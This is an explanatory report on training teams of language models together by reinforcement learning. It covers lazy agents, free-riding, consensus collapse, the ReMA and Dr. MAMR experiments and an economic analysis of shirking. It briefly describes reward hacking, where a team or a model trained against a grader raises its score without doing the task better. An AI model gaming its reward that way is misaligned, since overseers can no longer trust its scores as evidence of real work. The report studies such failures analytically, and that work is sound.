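# Lazy agents, free-riding and consensus collapse in jointly trained language-model teams

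## What does it mean to train language models as a team?

A language-model team is a group of language models, or copies of one model, that exchange text while working on the same task. One may draft a plan that another carries out, or several may propose answers and argue over them. Many teams consist of models that learned to work alone and coordinate only through written instructions. In joint training, developers instead have the team attempt many tasks, score the results, and adjust the members' weights (the numbers inside a network that determine its output) to make the behavior that distinguished high-scoring attempts more likely. This practice is new. When Zhang (2026) surveyed the field in May 2026, in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, nearly all the representative work fell within an 18-month window. Language-model teams can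 already be very large. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*.

Researchers have reported four ways a team can fail. In the lazy-agent problem, one agent does nearly all the work while a teammate contributes almost nothing. In consensus collapse, discussion leads every agent to the same wrong answer, even though one of them had the right one. In homogenization, the agents come to give the same answers and reason in similar ways, so a second opinion adds little. In reward hacking, the team raises its score without doing the task any better.

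### From a rollout to a change in the weights

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, 2018) sets out the standard picture of reinforcement learning, in which the learner is the agent and everything outside it is the environment. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new situation. In a language-model team, an agent is one model, or one copy of a model with its own instructions and history. Its actions are the text it writes, including messages to teammates and calls to tools such as a search engine. Its teammates are part of its environment, and because they are learning too, that environment keeps changing. This makes learning harder than it is for a single agent.

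A rollout is the complete record of one attempt at a task. For a team, it includes everything the members wrote, everything the tools returned, and the score.

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and training changes the probabilities of those tokens. At each step, the model's weights assign a probability to every possible next token, and calculus gives the small change in the weights that would have made the chosen token more likely. The basic training method, the policy gradient, multiplies that change by a number for how well the whole rollout went, adds up the results over all the tokens, and moves the weights a small step in that direction. This makes good rollouts more likely and bad ones less likely, but it doesn't identify which tokens made a rollout good.

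Multiplying updates by raw rewards makes them noisy, so practitioners first subtract a baseline, which is roughly the expected reward. Kapoor shows that this doesn't change the average direction of the update. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a rollout scored than comparable rollouts.

The baseline has to come from somewhere. An older method trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average reward as the baseline. For rollout *i* in a group with rewards *r*,

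A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

and every token of rollout *i* receives the same A_i. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) made the method widely known. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and simple rules scored them, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known one. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI avoided using another neural network to grade reasoning tasks, because such graders had proved vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs.

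### Four team attempts, worked through

The only change needed to extend GRPO from one agent to a team is to compare whole teams. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) has a team attempt the same problem eight times, independently. Each attempt earns one team reward, a score for the team's result that every member receives. Every token a member wrote then receives the team's advantage for that attempt.

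In a smaller case, a team of three agents, A, B and C, makes four attempts. Two succeed and score 1, and two fail and score 0. The mean score is 0.5, and each score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Team attempt | Team reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

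The exact size of the advantages depends on convention, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Statisticians often compute a standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of samples, which makes the advantages about ±0.87. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does not divide by the standard deviation, which makes them ±0.5. The signs are the same in every version.

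Dividing by the standard deviation does matter for lopsided groups, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. If only one of the four attempts had succeeded, its tokens would have received an advantage of about +1.73 and those of the three failures about −0.58. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the team would learn nothing from the problem. Zarov and colleagues discard such groups.

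Now suppose that in attempt 1 agent A solves the problem, B finds and repairs a mistake, and C writes only "Looks good to me." Each token of C's remark receives +1, exactly what A's and B's tokens receive, and C becomes more likely to write the same thing next time. In attempt 3 C may do careful work that a slip by A ruins, and all of C's tokens receive −1. (C does have to write something. Jha and colleagues and Zarov and colleagues both train only on tokens an agent generated itself, so a member that generates nothing has no tokens to train on. In the system of Jha and colleagues, the command with which C opens its inbox counts like anything else C writes, but the text of the messages it finds there does not.)

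Jha and colleagues argue in reply that behaviour gains probability when it separates winning teams from losing ones, while the pushes on behaviour common to both cancel out. In the example, if C writes "Looks good to me" in all four attempts, the pushes are +1, +1, −1 and −1, which sum to roughly zero. The comparison therefore neither rewards nor penalises constant idleness, and nothing pushes C to start working.

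The cancellation also holds only on average. If C idles in attempts 1, 2 and 3 and works in attempt 4, idling ends up with a net credit of +1 and working with −1, even if C made no difference to any of the results. Over many problems, these chance effects should average out. How quickly they do so is one part of the credit assignment problem, which is to work out which agent, message or step deserves credit for a shared result. Some researchers address this problem directly with counterfactual credit, which compares the actual result with what it would have been if an agent or message had been absent or different.

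### Who talks to whom

Four arrangements recur in this research. In the smallest, a planner and a solver take turns. The planner breaks the problem down and comments on progress, and the solver does the detailed work. In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such a system on mathematics problems. Each agent's turn is added to what the other reads next, so an empty turn early on affects everything after it. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the final answer earns a reward in this arrangement, and that training spreads this reward evenly over all the turns.

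In debate, by contrast, the debating agents all have the same role. Each writes an answer, reads the others' answers, and revises its own over several rounds. A majority vote or a summarizing agent then settles the final answer. The debate systems that Liu and colleagues review use only prompts and leave the models' weights fixed. Evidence about how these teams argue therefore comes from models that were trained separately, and it may not apply to models trained together.

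Larger jobs often go to an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task, starts other agents (workers) and combines their results. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines a version in which the orchestrator creates its workers during the task and gives each one a role, tools and its own underlying model. The workers can run in parallel. The best-known trained example is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which uses up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps, according to company figures cited in Zhang's survey.

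A team is not jointly trained if only its orchestrator is trained. Zarov and colleagues report that Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and froze the workers, citing instability and the difficulty of assigning credit. In Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues' own system, a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, which communicate over a message board, and training uses tokens from the CEO and all the specialists.

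Here, "swarm" means a team of equals with no one in charge, whereas *SwarmBench* uses "Agent Swarm" for the hierarchy under an orchestrator. In Jha and colleagues' swarm, several copies of one model run at the same time, each on its own copy of the task, with no roles or turn order. An agent can message one teammate or all of them at any time, and it can leave its own inbox unread. It sees its teammates' messages but not their reasoning.

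### Whose weights, and whose reward

In any of these arrangements, the agents can run on shared or separate weights. With shared weights, one network fills every role, and the agents differ only in their instructions and the text they have been given so far. Wan and colleagues tried both options. They first trained two copies of a model in alternation, freezing one while they updated the other. Later they used a single set of weights with two different system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of an agent's text). With shared weights, they no longer had to swap models in and out of memory, and they could train both roles at once.

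It also means that training in one role can affect behavior in all the others. If training makes C more likely to say "Looks good to me", A may pick up some of the habit in similar situations, because it runs on the same weights. Zarov and colleagues compare the shared weights to a gene pool.

Agents with separate weights can develop different behaviors during training, but they require more hardware. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) gives each model its own pool of processors. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, two small models with separate weights summarize the same post, one briefly and one at length, and receive a joint reward based on both summaries.

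The other choice is what to reward. An individual reward scores one agent's own result and goes to that agent alone. Liu and colleagues object that such rewards need careful design for every role and can set agents against each other, whereas a joint reward lets the agents specialize however the task requires. The weakness of the team reward is the one in the worked example: everyone gets the same number, whoever earned it. Mixtures exist as well. *Stronger-MAS* adds a weighted team reward to a role-specific one,

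r_i = α · r_team + r_i,local

where α sets the weight of the shared part. When one agent writes a program and another writes tests for it, the team part is the share of a trusted set of tests that the program passes.

A team reward must combine several agents' results into one number, and there are different ways to do this. Jha and colleagues count a success if at least one agent reaches the correct final answer. They then subtract up to a quarter of the reward in proportion to the tokens the team used, so a successful team that used half its token allowance scores 0.875, and an unsuccessful team scores 0 regardless of how many it used. They argue that averaging the agents' results would encourage each agent to solve the problem separately and then argue toward a consensus. Adding the results together would give bigger teams a higher reward just for having more agents. Zarov and colleagues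 do use a sum, but they add up the rewards the task gives to any agent along the way, in settings such as trading or software development where partial progress has value.

Because of the token penalty, a winning team scores slightly higher if its spare member stays quiet. This is sensible when the member has nothing to add, but the team gets the same higher score even when the member had something useful to add.

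### The lazy agent before language models

The term "lazy agent" was in use before anyone trained language models as a team. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper, describes experiments in which small networks moved two players around a grid maze for a single joint reward. When one central learner controlled both players, it often settled on a policy in which one was active and the other did almost nothing. The paper explains this in terms of exploration, or trying new actions, which all reinforcement learning depends on. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent that experiments gets in its way and lowers the team reward. The second agent therefore learns to stop experimenting and never becomes good at the task.

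They illustrate this with a soccer example credited to Matthew Hausknecht's 2016 thesis. Two players learn together, with the number of goals as the team reward. One becomes the better scorer. The weaker player's shots turn out worse on average, so that player learns to avoid shooting.

Their remedy was to learn, from the team reward alone, a separate value for each agent's actions, with the values adding up to the team's total. This worked much better than central control across seven tasks, but it didn't always prevent laziness by itself. In a game where two players fetch objects through a single corridor, one agent still became lazy until the researchers gave both the same weights. Two agents with identical weights behave identically in identical situations, which makes it hard for one to do nothing while the other works. This protection weakens once each agent also receives a role, because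 agents with different roles can behave differently in the same situation. The same is true of language-model teams that share weights but receive different instructions.

An agent is lazy if it contributes little, whatever the cause. A free-rider contributes little because its own reward is higher if others do the work, even where the team would do better with its help. The weaker soccer player is lazy but not a free-rider, because a goal counts the same for both players and the team is better off when the weaker player, at its present level of skill, doesn't shoot. The team still loses a potential second scorer. Free-riding requires rewards that can differ between agents, as when each agent earns points for its own correct answer, is penalized for its own effort, and can wait for a teammate to post the solution. Laziness and free-riding can produce the same transcript, in which one agent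 works and another writes "Looks good to me." Changing the incentives may put the free-rider to work, but the soccer player already has the right incentive and needs practice at shooting.

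## Why does one agent stop contributing when two are trained together?

The best-documented lazy agent in a jointly trained language-model team is the solver in ReMA, a planner-and-solver system that Wan and colleagues built for mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained the same system and found that the solver gradually stopped solving the problems.

In one of their transcripts, for example, the team had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner noticed that L appears twice, missed that E does too, and worked out an answer itself, 7!/2! = 2,520. The solver sent an empty reply. The planner then declared the task finished, and the solver copied out 2,520. The correct answer is 7!/(2! · 2!) = 1,260, and a solver that had counted the letters might well have found it.

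This is laziness rather than free-riding, because the two agents shared one reward and the solver gained nothing by leaving the work to the planner. Unlike the player who stops shooting in the soccer example, the solver wasn't the weaker of the two, since both agents ran on the same weights.

Wan and colleagues had already seen agents go idle. In one experiment, the planner could split the problem into parts, rewrite it more simply, or pass it on with an empty plan. A planner with 1 billion parameters quickly settled on the empty plan, which was the easiest way to avoid penalties for badly formatted output. One with 8 billion learned to vary its choice with the difficulty of the problem. When they later let the planner and solver exchange several messages, some limits on the number and length of turns led to empty replies after a few turns, and others led to endless repetition. But in a run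 with up to 30 turns, accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70%, and scores on seven benchmarks improved by about 5% on average. So a planner and a solver can be trained together without either going idle, or at least without lowering the score.

### Hiding a message to see what changes

A solver that contributes nothing can return a blank reply, which is easy to spot, or paraphrase the planner at length. To detect both, Zhang and colleagues adapted a technique that *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used to find the important sentences in a single model's reasoning.

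The researchers take a finished conversation, pick one message, and record the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the next message. Then they block the model's attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text) to the chosen message in every layer and record the probabilities again. The influence of the chosen message is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ. If hiding a message changes almost nothing, the next agent would have written much the same without it.

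Both agents had substantial influence before ReMA training, but afterwards the solver had much less than the planner. Zhang and colleagues also tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through training. The solver's influence rose slightly at first, then fell steadily towards zero, while the planner's grew. After about 150 training steps, the team's reward collapsed to zero. A 3-billion-parameter model collapsed after only 20 steps, although the researchers had given it easier training problems to rule out difficulty as the cause.

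Zhang and colleagues then tried to fix this by instructing the planner not to calculate the final answer and the solver never to give a blank reply. This narrowed the gap in influence but did not close it. The table gives the scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, along with those for Dr. MAMR, the remedy they later developed.

| 7B system | MATH500 score | Problems solved | Solver's influence |
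|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 | 375 | Substantial |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 | 372 | Far below the planner's |
| ReMA with the new instructions | 75.6 | 378 | Recovered in part, still below untrained |
| Dr. MAMR | 78.4 | 392 | Rises during training |

(Their main results give Dr. MAMR 78.6, which is one more problem.)

The fall from 75.0 to 74.4, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to laziness, is a difference of three problems out of 500. That is smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.9 points for a score near 75%. The team's accuracy therefore barely changed when the solver lost most of its influence. With the new instructions, the team scored higher than the untrained system even though the solver had less influence than it did there. This suggests that the untrained solver's messages affected the planner's next message but did little to improve the answer.

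Zhang and colleagues also appear to have reused these numbers from Wan and colleagues, who had already published 75.0 and 74.4 for the same model on the same benchmark. The earlier 75.0 was for a single model reasoning step by step, and the 74.4 was for a version of ReMA in which the planner writes one plan and the solver answers once. All seven benchmark scores that Zhang and colleagues list for the untrained 7B system match the earlier figures to the second decimal, as do four of their seven for ReMA. If they reused the old scores, the drop from 75.0 to 74.4 isn't evidence about longer conversations. The influence measurements don't depend on these scores and are the stronger evidence that the solver went idle.

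### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of the training formula. In the multi-turn version of GRPO, a rollout has T turns, each consisting of a planner message and a solver reply. The formula averages over the turns by dividing each turn's update by T. Wan and colleagues did this in their version to stop long conversations from dominating training. Without the division, a rollout with 20 turns would count ten times as much as one with two.

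The argument compares two rollouts that begin identically and earn the same reward, one short and one long. Let Z_t be the update that turn *t* would contribute without the division. Its actual contribution is

g_t = Z_t / T

and the ratio between the two rollouts is

|g_t(short)| / |g_t(long)| = (T_long / T_short) / κ, where κ = |Z_t(long)| / |Z_t(short)|

The short rollout therefore gets the larger update unless the long one's update, before division by the number of turns, is at least T_long / T_short times as large. For rollouts of 2 and 6 turns, that ratio is 3. Zhang and colleagues also observed that, in the first 20 training steps, rollouts with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than the others. The explanation is that idling shortens the conversation and short conversations get larger updates, so the solver learns to idle.

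This works for rollouts that succeed but causes problems for those that fail. Suppose again that two of a team's four attempts succeed, with an advantage of +1 each, and two fail, with an advantage of −1 each.

| Rollout | Turns | Advantage | Update per turn, divided by T | Update per turn, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short success | 2 | +1 | +0.50 | +1 |
| Long success | 6 | +1 | +0.17 | +1 |
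| Short failure | 2 | −1 | −0.50 | −1 |
| Long failure | 6 | −1 | −0.17 | −1 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the bias towards short rollouts also holds when both rollouts fail, because the shorter one "is penalized less". Their own theorem implies the opposite, because the short rollout gets the larger update, and a larger update is a larger penalty when the advantage is negative. In the table, each turn of the short failure is penalized three times as much as each turn of the long one.

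Research on single models supports this. GRPO normally divides each answer's loss by its number of tokens, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that this gives short correct answers larger updates than long correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that short wrong answers are also penalized more heavily than long wrong ones, so training on wrong answers alone encourages longer answers.

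### When short rollouts still win

Once failures count too, dividing by the number of turns creates no bias towards idling, as long as the solver's first reply fixes that number. The division then changes only how fast the solver learns. Suppose the first reply is either a blank, which always leads to a two-turn rollout, or real work, which always leads to six turns, and each succeeds half the time. The updates are +0.50 and −0.50 for the blank and +0.17 and −0.17 for the working reply, so both average zero. If blanks succeeded less often than work, their average update would be negative, and dividing by 2 rather than 6 would make it more negative.

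That changes if the number of turns also depends on how well things are going. Say that a blank reply leads to a two-turn rollout when the planner quickly finds the answer alone, but to a six-turn failure when it doesn't. The blank's updates are now +0.50 and −0.17. They add up to +0.33, so the solver becomes more likely to leave its first reply blank, although blanks still fail half the time. Working replies, which take six turns either way, still add up to zero. In general, for all the rollouts that contain a given reply,

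average of A/T = (average of A) × (average of 1/T) + covariance of A and 1/T

where A is the advantage. The last term is the bias. It favors idling when a rollout with an idle solver tends to be short if it succeeds and long if it fails. It works against idling when such rollouts fail quickly, and the ELLIPSE conversation was wrong after just two turns.

So the explanation only works if short rollouts succeed more often. Zhang and colleagues show that rollouts with an idle solver are short, but don't report whether short rollouts do succeed more often. It's plausible that they do, since easy problems take fewer turns. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), a study of single models that use tools such as a code interpreter, offers some support. These models tended to retry after a tool call failed, and rollouts that ended in a wrong answer contained more of these retries. If planners and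 solvers also keep retrying when they are stuck, the bias is real.

Removing the division also biases the update. A failed six-turn rollout then lowers the probability of six turns at full strength, while a successful two-turn rollout raises the probability of only two. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* measured a similar effect by comparing equal weight per token, which makes long rollouts count for more, with equal weight per rollout. The extra weight on long rollouts turned the overall credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches. By analogy, an undivided update could train a team to talk less if its longest discussions are about the problems it gets wrong.

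Dr. MAMR keeps a second division in the formula, which divides the update within each turn by the number of tokens in the reply. A blank reply consists of little more than the token that ends it, so that token carries the whole update for the reply, while the first token of a 200-token reply carries only 1/200 of it. Training therefore strongly reinforces a blank reply in a successful rollout and discourages one equally strongly in a failed rollout. Zhang and colleagues argue that the bias from turns is much more pronounced than the bias from tokens, because a conversation has far fewer turns than tokens. But the size of the bias depends on the ratio between short and long cases, and replies can differ in length by a factor of hundreds. If length bias made the solver lazy, tokens may have contributed more than turns.

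### Other reasons to go idle

Dividing by the number of turns, T, can't explain why the 1-billion-parameter planner learned to write empty plans, because each rollout in that experiment had a single turn, so T was always 1. Penalties for bad formatting were enough to cause the behavior.

Judging by the ELLIPSE transcript, the planner's instructions may be another cause. ReMA's original prompt told the planner to explore approaches, break the solution into steps and reflect on the results, but it didn't tell the planner to leave the calculation to the solver. The planner runs on the same weights as the solver, so it can calculate just as well. Once the planner has put an answer in its message, the solver has little to add. A blank reply then earns about the same team reward as a careful one, so the reward doesn't train the solver to write careful replies. Wan and colleagues had foreseen part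 of this problem. In their default reward scheme, the planner loses a point if it writes an answer in the format reserved for final answers, such as a box. But the planner in the transcript didn't box its answer of 2,520, so a rule like that wouldn't have penalized it.

This explanation fits the partial success of the new instructions, which forbade the planner to calculate the final answer. But the same instructions also forbade the solver to send blanks, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately, so the result doesn't prove the explanation.

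The collapse in reward after step 150 is weaker evidence for laziness than it looks, because *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that GRPO also collapsed when training models for multi-turn tasks outside planner-solver teams. Removing the division by the standard deviation didn't prevent that collapse, nor did dropping the penalty for drifting from the original model or spreading the rollouts over more questions. *Turn-PPO* attributes the collapse to noisy advantage estimates and too much training on the easier turns.

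*Dr. MAS* (2026) offers an explanation specific to teams. If agents with different jobs earn different rewards on average, a single baseline is wrong for each of them, and the updates can suddenly become very large. The paper computes a separate baseline for each agent to prevent this. The problem should be mild in a pair that takes strict turns and shares one reward, but it shows that a team can collapse for reasons unrelated to one member idling. The ReMA solver's loss of influence could have caused the collapse in ReMA's reward, resulted from it, or done neither.

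### Dr. MAMR

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, whose name is short for "Multi-Agent Meta-Reasoning Done Right", makes three changes. It drops the division by T, pays each agent a bonus for influencing the next message, and teaches the solver to discard its earlier work and start again. The advantage of each message becomes

A_step = A_outcome + 0.1 · C + 0.1 · R

where C is the influence bonus and R the reward for restarting, both rescaled to a comparable range.

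Generating many alternative continuations to compare would take too much compute during training, so Dr. MAMR estimates the influence bonus from the one successor each message has in a rollout. It compares how probable that successor was with the message visible and with it removed, then averages the result over similar messages from other rollouts. Messages count as similar if their vectors, produced by a small language model, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. The averaging is loosely modeled on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a group.

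Averaging makes the estimate less dependent on the exact wording of one message, but it also obscures differences in context. "Looks good to me" may be a useful confirmation in one conversation and a failure to spot an error in another, yet it gets nearly the same bonus in both.

There is a more basic problem with the formula as printed. The influence of a message is

Δ = log p(next message, with this one removed) − log p(next message, with this one visible)

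Suppose the next message has a probability of 0.6 when the solver's reply is visible and 0.2 when it is removed. (Real messages have far lower probabilities, but only the ratio matters.) The reply clearly affected the message, and Δ = log 0.2 − log 0.6 = −1.1. For a blank reply, the two probabilities are about equal and Δ is about 0. Since 0 is greater than −1.1, Dr. MAMR, taken literally, gives the blank reply the larger bonus. The rescaling that Zhang and colleagues describe doesn't change this order, and the full objective in their appendix also adds the bonus rather than subtracting it.

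This is probably a misprint. In the experiments, the influence of both agents rose during training, which would be unlikely if they received a bonus for having no influence. The restart reward correctly uses the same order of subtraction, so one formula may have been copied from the other. Anyone rebuilding the method from the paper should reverse the sign.

### Starting again

When the solver does more work, the conversation takes more turns, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models in long conversations often commit to an early guess and fail to recover from it. The restart is meant to address this problem. They first tested it without further training, by taking agents already trained with ReMA and telling the solver that it could discard its earlier reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 8% on two of the harder benchmarks.

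In Dr. MAMR, the solver can write a restart token. Training then compares the probability of the final answer when the whole conversation is visible with its probability when all the solver's messages from before the restart are hidden. The restart earns +1 if those messages made a correct answer less probable or a wrong answer more probable, and −1 if they did the opposite. This comparison doesn't show what would have happened if the solver had continued without restarting.

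The base models rarely restarted on their own, so the researchers first trained them on examples of restarts. They made these examples by having OpenAI's GPT-4o insert a few steps of faulty reasoning, followed by a restart, into good conversations.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with an odd example of a cured lazy agent. In a geometry problem about the four points where two parabolas cross a circle, the solver finds the points, restarts, and finds the same points again. Zhang and colleagues say the restart helped it recover from a mistake, but the points were right the first time. The planner then works out the width, height and area, and the solver copies the answer.

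### Results against a single agent

A team takes more compute to run than one model, so the most important comparison is with a single agent trained by ordinary GRPO. The table gives average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models.

| Model size | Untrained | ReMA | Single agent, GRPO | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 30.63 | 42.62 | 45.70 | 48.07 |
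| 7B | 50.24 | 51.97 | 55.08 | 58.43 |
| 14B | 55.41 | 57.24 | 58.05 | 62.49 |

ReMA scores higher than the untrained models at every size, so training helped overall even though the solver stopped contributing. But it scores lower than the single agent at every size, which means that adding the second agent hurt performance. Dr. MAMR outscores the single agent by 2.4 points at 3B, 3.4 at 7B and 4.4 at 14B.

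Some of these gains rest on very few problems. AIME24, a high-school competition, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. At 14B, Dr. MAMR solved eight of them (26.67) and the single agent solved five (16.67). On AMC23, which has 40 problems, Dr. MAMR solved three more than the single agent. Because the average weights each benchmark equally, these six extra problems account for 2.5 points of the 4.4-point average gain. At 7B, four extra problems on the same two benchmarks account for 1.5 points of the 3.4-point gain.

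The remaining gain is more solid. On OlympiadBench, a much larger set of hard problems, Dr. MAMR beat the single agent by 3.7 points at 7B and 8.8 at 14B. On the two easiest benchmarks, their scores were close, with the single agent slightly ahead on both at 14B. This is roughly what we would expect if a second agent helps mainly on hard problems. But Dr. MAMR was also given extra training on GPT-4o's restart examples, and Zhang and colleagues describe nothing similar for the single agent, so some of the gain may come from those examples rather than from teamwork.

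To see which parts of the remedy mattered, they removed one part at a time from the 7B system and tested each resulting version on four benchmarks. The last column is the unweighted average of the four scores.

| 7B system | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. MAMR | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 | 50.0 |
| With division by T restored | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 | 45.0 |
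| Without the influence bonus | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 | 43.6 |
| Without restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 | 47.2 |
| Single agent, GRPO | 16.67 | 55.00 | 64.60 | 48.60 | 46.2 |
| ReMA | 13.33 | 50.00 | 57.92 | 42.58 | 41.0 |

Restoring the division by T lowers accuracy by 5 points on average, so the division does seem to do harm. But the system with the division restored still beats ReMA by 4 points, and removing the influence bonus lowers accuracy more than restoring the division does. If dividing by T were the root of the problem, one would expect restoring it to do more damage than removing the bonus. Zhang and colleagues say that dropping the division reduces the laziness but does not eliminate it. Because these tests measured accuracy rather than influence, they show which parts raise the score, but not which part got the solver working again.

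Without the influence bonus, or with the division restored, the team scores lower than a single agent. Only the full system and the version without restarts beat the single agent on average, and the version without restarts does so by one point.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a more familiar remedy on ReMA: a separate model that grades every turn. Training collapsed after 30 steps, which they attributed to reward hacking. But the collapse may have another cause, because their formula adds the grade to the ratio of a turn's new probability to its old one, rather than to the advantage. GRPO uses this ratio to limit the size of its updates. Once the ratio passes a ceiling a little above 1, GRPO stops making a successful turn more likely but still makes a failed turn less likely. A high grade would immediately lift the ratio past the ceiling, so the team would learn from its failures and hardly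 at all from its successes. If the code matches the formula, this could make training collapse without any reward hacking, and the experiment is weak evidence about whether grading each turn would help.

### Is influence the same as contribution?

The planner's 2,520 was wrong, but it had as much influence as a message can have, because the solver copied it out and stopped. Influence measures how much a message changes what comes next, for better or worse. A bonus for influence therefore rewards a persuasive mistake as readily as a good idea, and only the team reward discourages the mistake.

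Useful messages can also have little influence. If the solver checks the planner's calculation and finds it correct, the planner's next message may be much the same as it would have been without the check. The check was still useful, because it would have mattered if the calculation had been wrong. The solver may also establish a fact that the planner only uses three turns later, which a measure that stops at the next message can miss. The formula can't give a value to the solver's final reply, which contains the answer the team is graded on, because no message follows it.

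Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 reasoning traces from a single model, each about 144 sentences long, and found that which sentences mattered most depended on how they measured importance. When they cut the reasoning short after each sentence and forced the model to answer, the sentences that changed the answer most were calculations. When they instead replaced a sentence with a different one and let the model continue to the end, repeating this 100 times, the sentences that mattered most were plans and changes of mind. Calculations mattered less in this test because the model usually did them anyway. A solver whose job is to calculate would therefore look essential under the first test but not under the second.

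Hiding a sentence, the technique Zhang and colleagues borrowed, gave results that agreed only weakly with those from replacing it. The average rank correlation was 0.20, and 0.34 for sentences close together. Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial, given that hiding a sentence captures only its direct effect and that the replacement measure is noisy. They also warn that hiding text could put a model in a situation unlike any in its training and so make it behave unusually.

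These objections apply mainly to comparing the planner with the solver at a single moment, since planning may register more strongly than calculating. They apply less to the decline that Zhang and colleagues saw during training, because the solver had the same job at step 150 as at the start. By step 150, hiding the solver's messages made almost no difference to what the planner wrote next.

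## When does it pay an agent to leave the work to others?

The solver in ReMA gained nothing by going idle, but a free-rider gains by leaving the work to others. The standard analysis of free-riding comes from economics, in Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). It concerns people who produce something together, where everyone can see the total output but not how much effort each person made.

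Suppose an agent's effort adds ΔY to the team's output and costs the agent c, and the agent receives a share α of the output. The effort is worth making for the group if ΔY is greater than c, but it only pays the agent if α · ΔY is greater than c. Free-riding is a problem when

α · ΔY < c < ΔY

For example, two agents might split a reward equally. One of them can check a calculation, which would raise the expected reward by 0.4 but carry a penalty of 0.3 for the checker alone. The group would gain 0.1 overall, but the checker's share of the increase would be only 0.2, less than its penalty, so it doesn't check.

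One might hope to fix this by dividing the reward more cleverly. Holmstrom's analysis rules that out if the members must divide the whole output among themselves and nobody can observe individual effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof. An agent makes the right amount of effort only if it receives all of the extra output that its effort produces, so its share of any extra output has to be 1. That has to hold for every agent, but the shares also have to add up to 1, which is impossible with two or more agents. (This short version covers only smooth sharing rules. Border also gives a longer one that covers the rest.)

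A team can avoid this problem by not dividing all of its output among its members. Each member could receive a fixed payment if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short. If one member shirks, everyone loses their payment, including the shirker. The payments add up to less than the output, so somebody outside the team has to keep the difference. Holmstrom took this as a reason why firms with outside owners may do better than partnerships.

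Reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty because a reward is a number, which developers can copy instead of dividing. If a team of four receives a team reward of 1, every agent gets 1, not 0.25. In the example, the checker would receive the full 0.4 and would check. If effort carries no penalty, or if the penalty is subtracted from the team reward, any action that raises one agent's reward raises everyone's equally. An agent may still become lazy, but not because laziness gives it a higher reward than its teammates get.

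An agent regains the motive to leave the work to others if working lowers its own reward but not its teammates'. Say that either of two agents can solve a problem, both get 1 if it's solved, and whoever solves it loses 0.2. Each would rather have the other solve it, because 1 is better than 0.8. Each would still solve it if it knew that the other wouldn't, but without knowing this they may both wait. Penalizing each agent for its own tokens would create this kind of individual loss.

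Individual rewards also restore the motive to free-ride. An agent rewarded only for its own answer gains nothing when its teammates benefit, so even a tiny drawback to helping them is enough to stop it.

### Four agents, four numbers

Jha and colleagues tested this on jointly trained teams, using a task that no agent can solve alone except by guessing. Each of four agents receives a private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if at least one agent submits a list of all four in ascending order. The difficulty is in sending one's own number, reading the others' messages and waiting until everyone has reported, rather than in the sorting.

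The agents were copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained it in three ways, with the same number of attempts each time. The first used the team reward, with its deduction of up to a quarter for the tokens the whole team used. The deduction hardly discourages sharing, since a 40-token message reduces the reward by only about 0.0003. The second used individual rewards, which scored each agent on its own list and applied the same deduction. The third, imitation, ignored failed attempts and trained the model to reproduce everything that successful teams had written.

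They then tested each version on 32 new problems, six times each.

| Training | Success | Attempts solved, out of 192 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 3 |
| Individual reward | 12.5% | 24 |
| Imitation of successful teams | 34.9% | 67 |
| Team reward | 93.2% | 179 |

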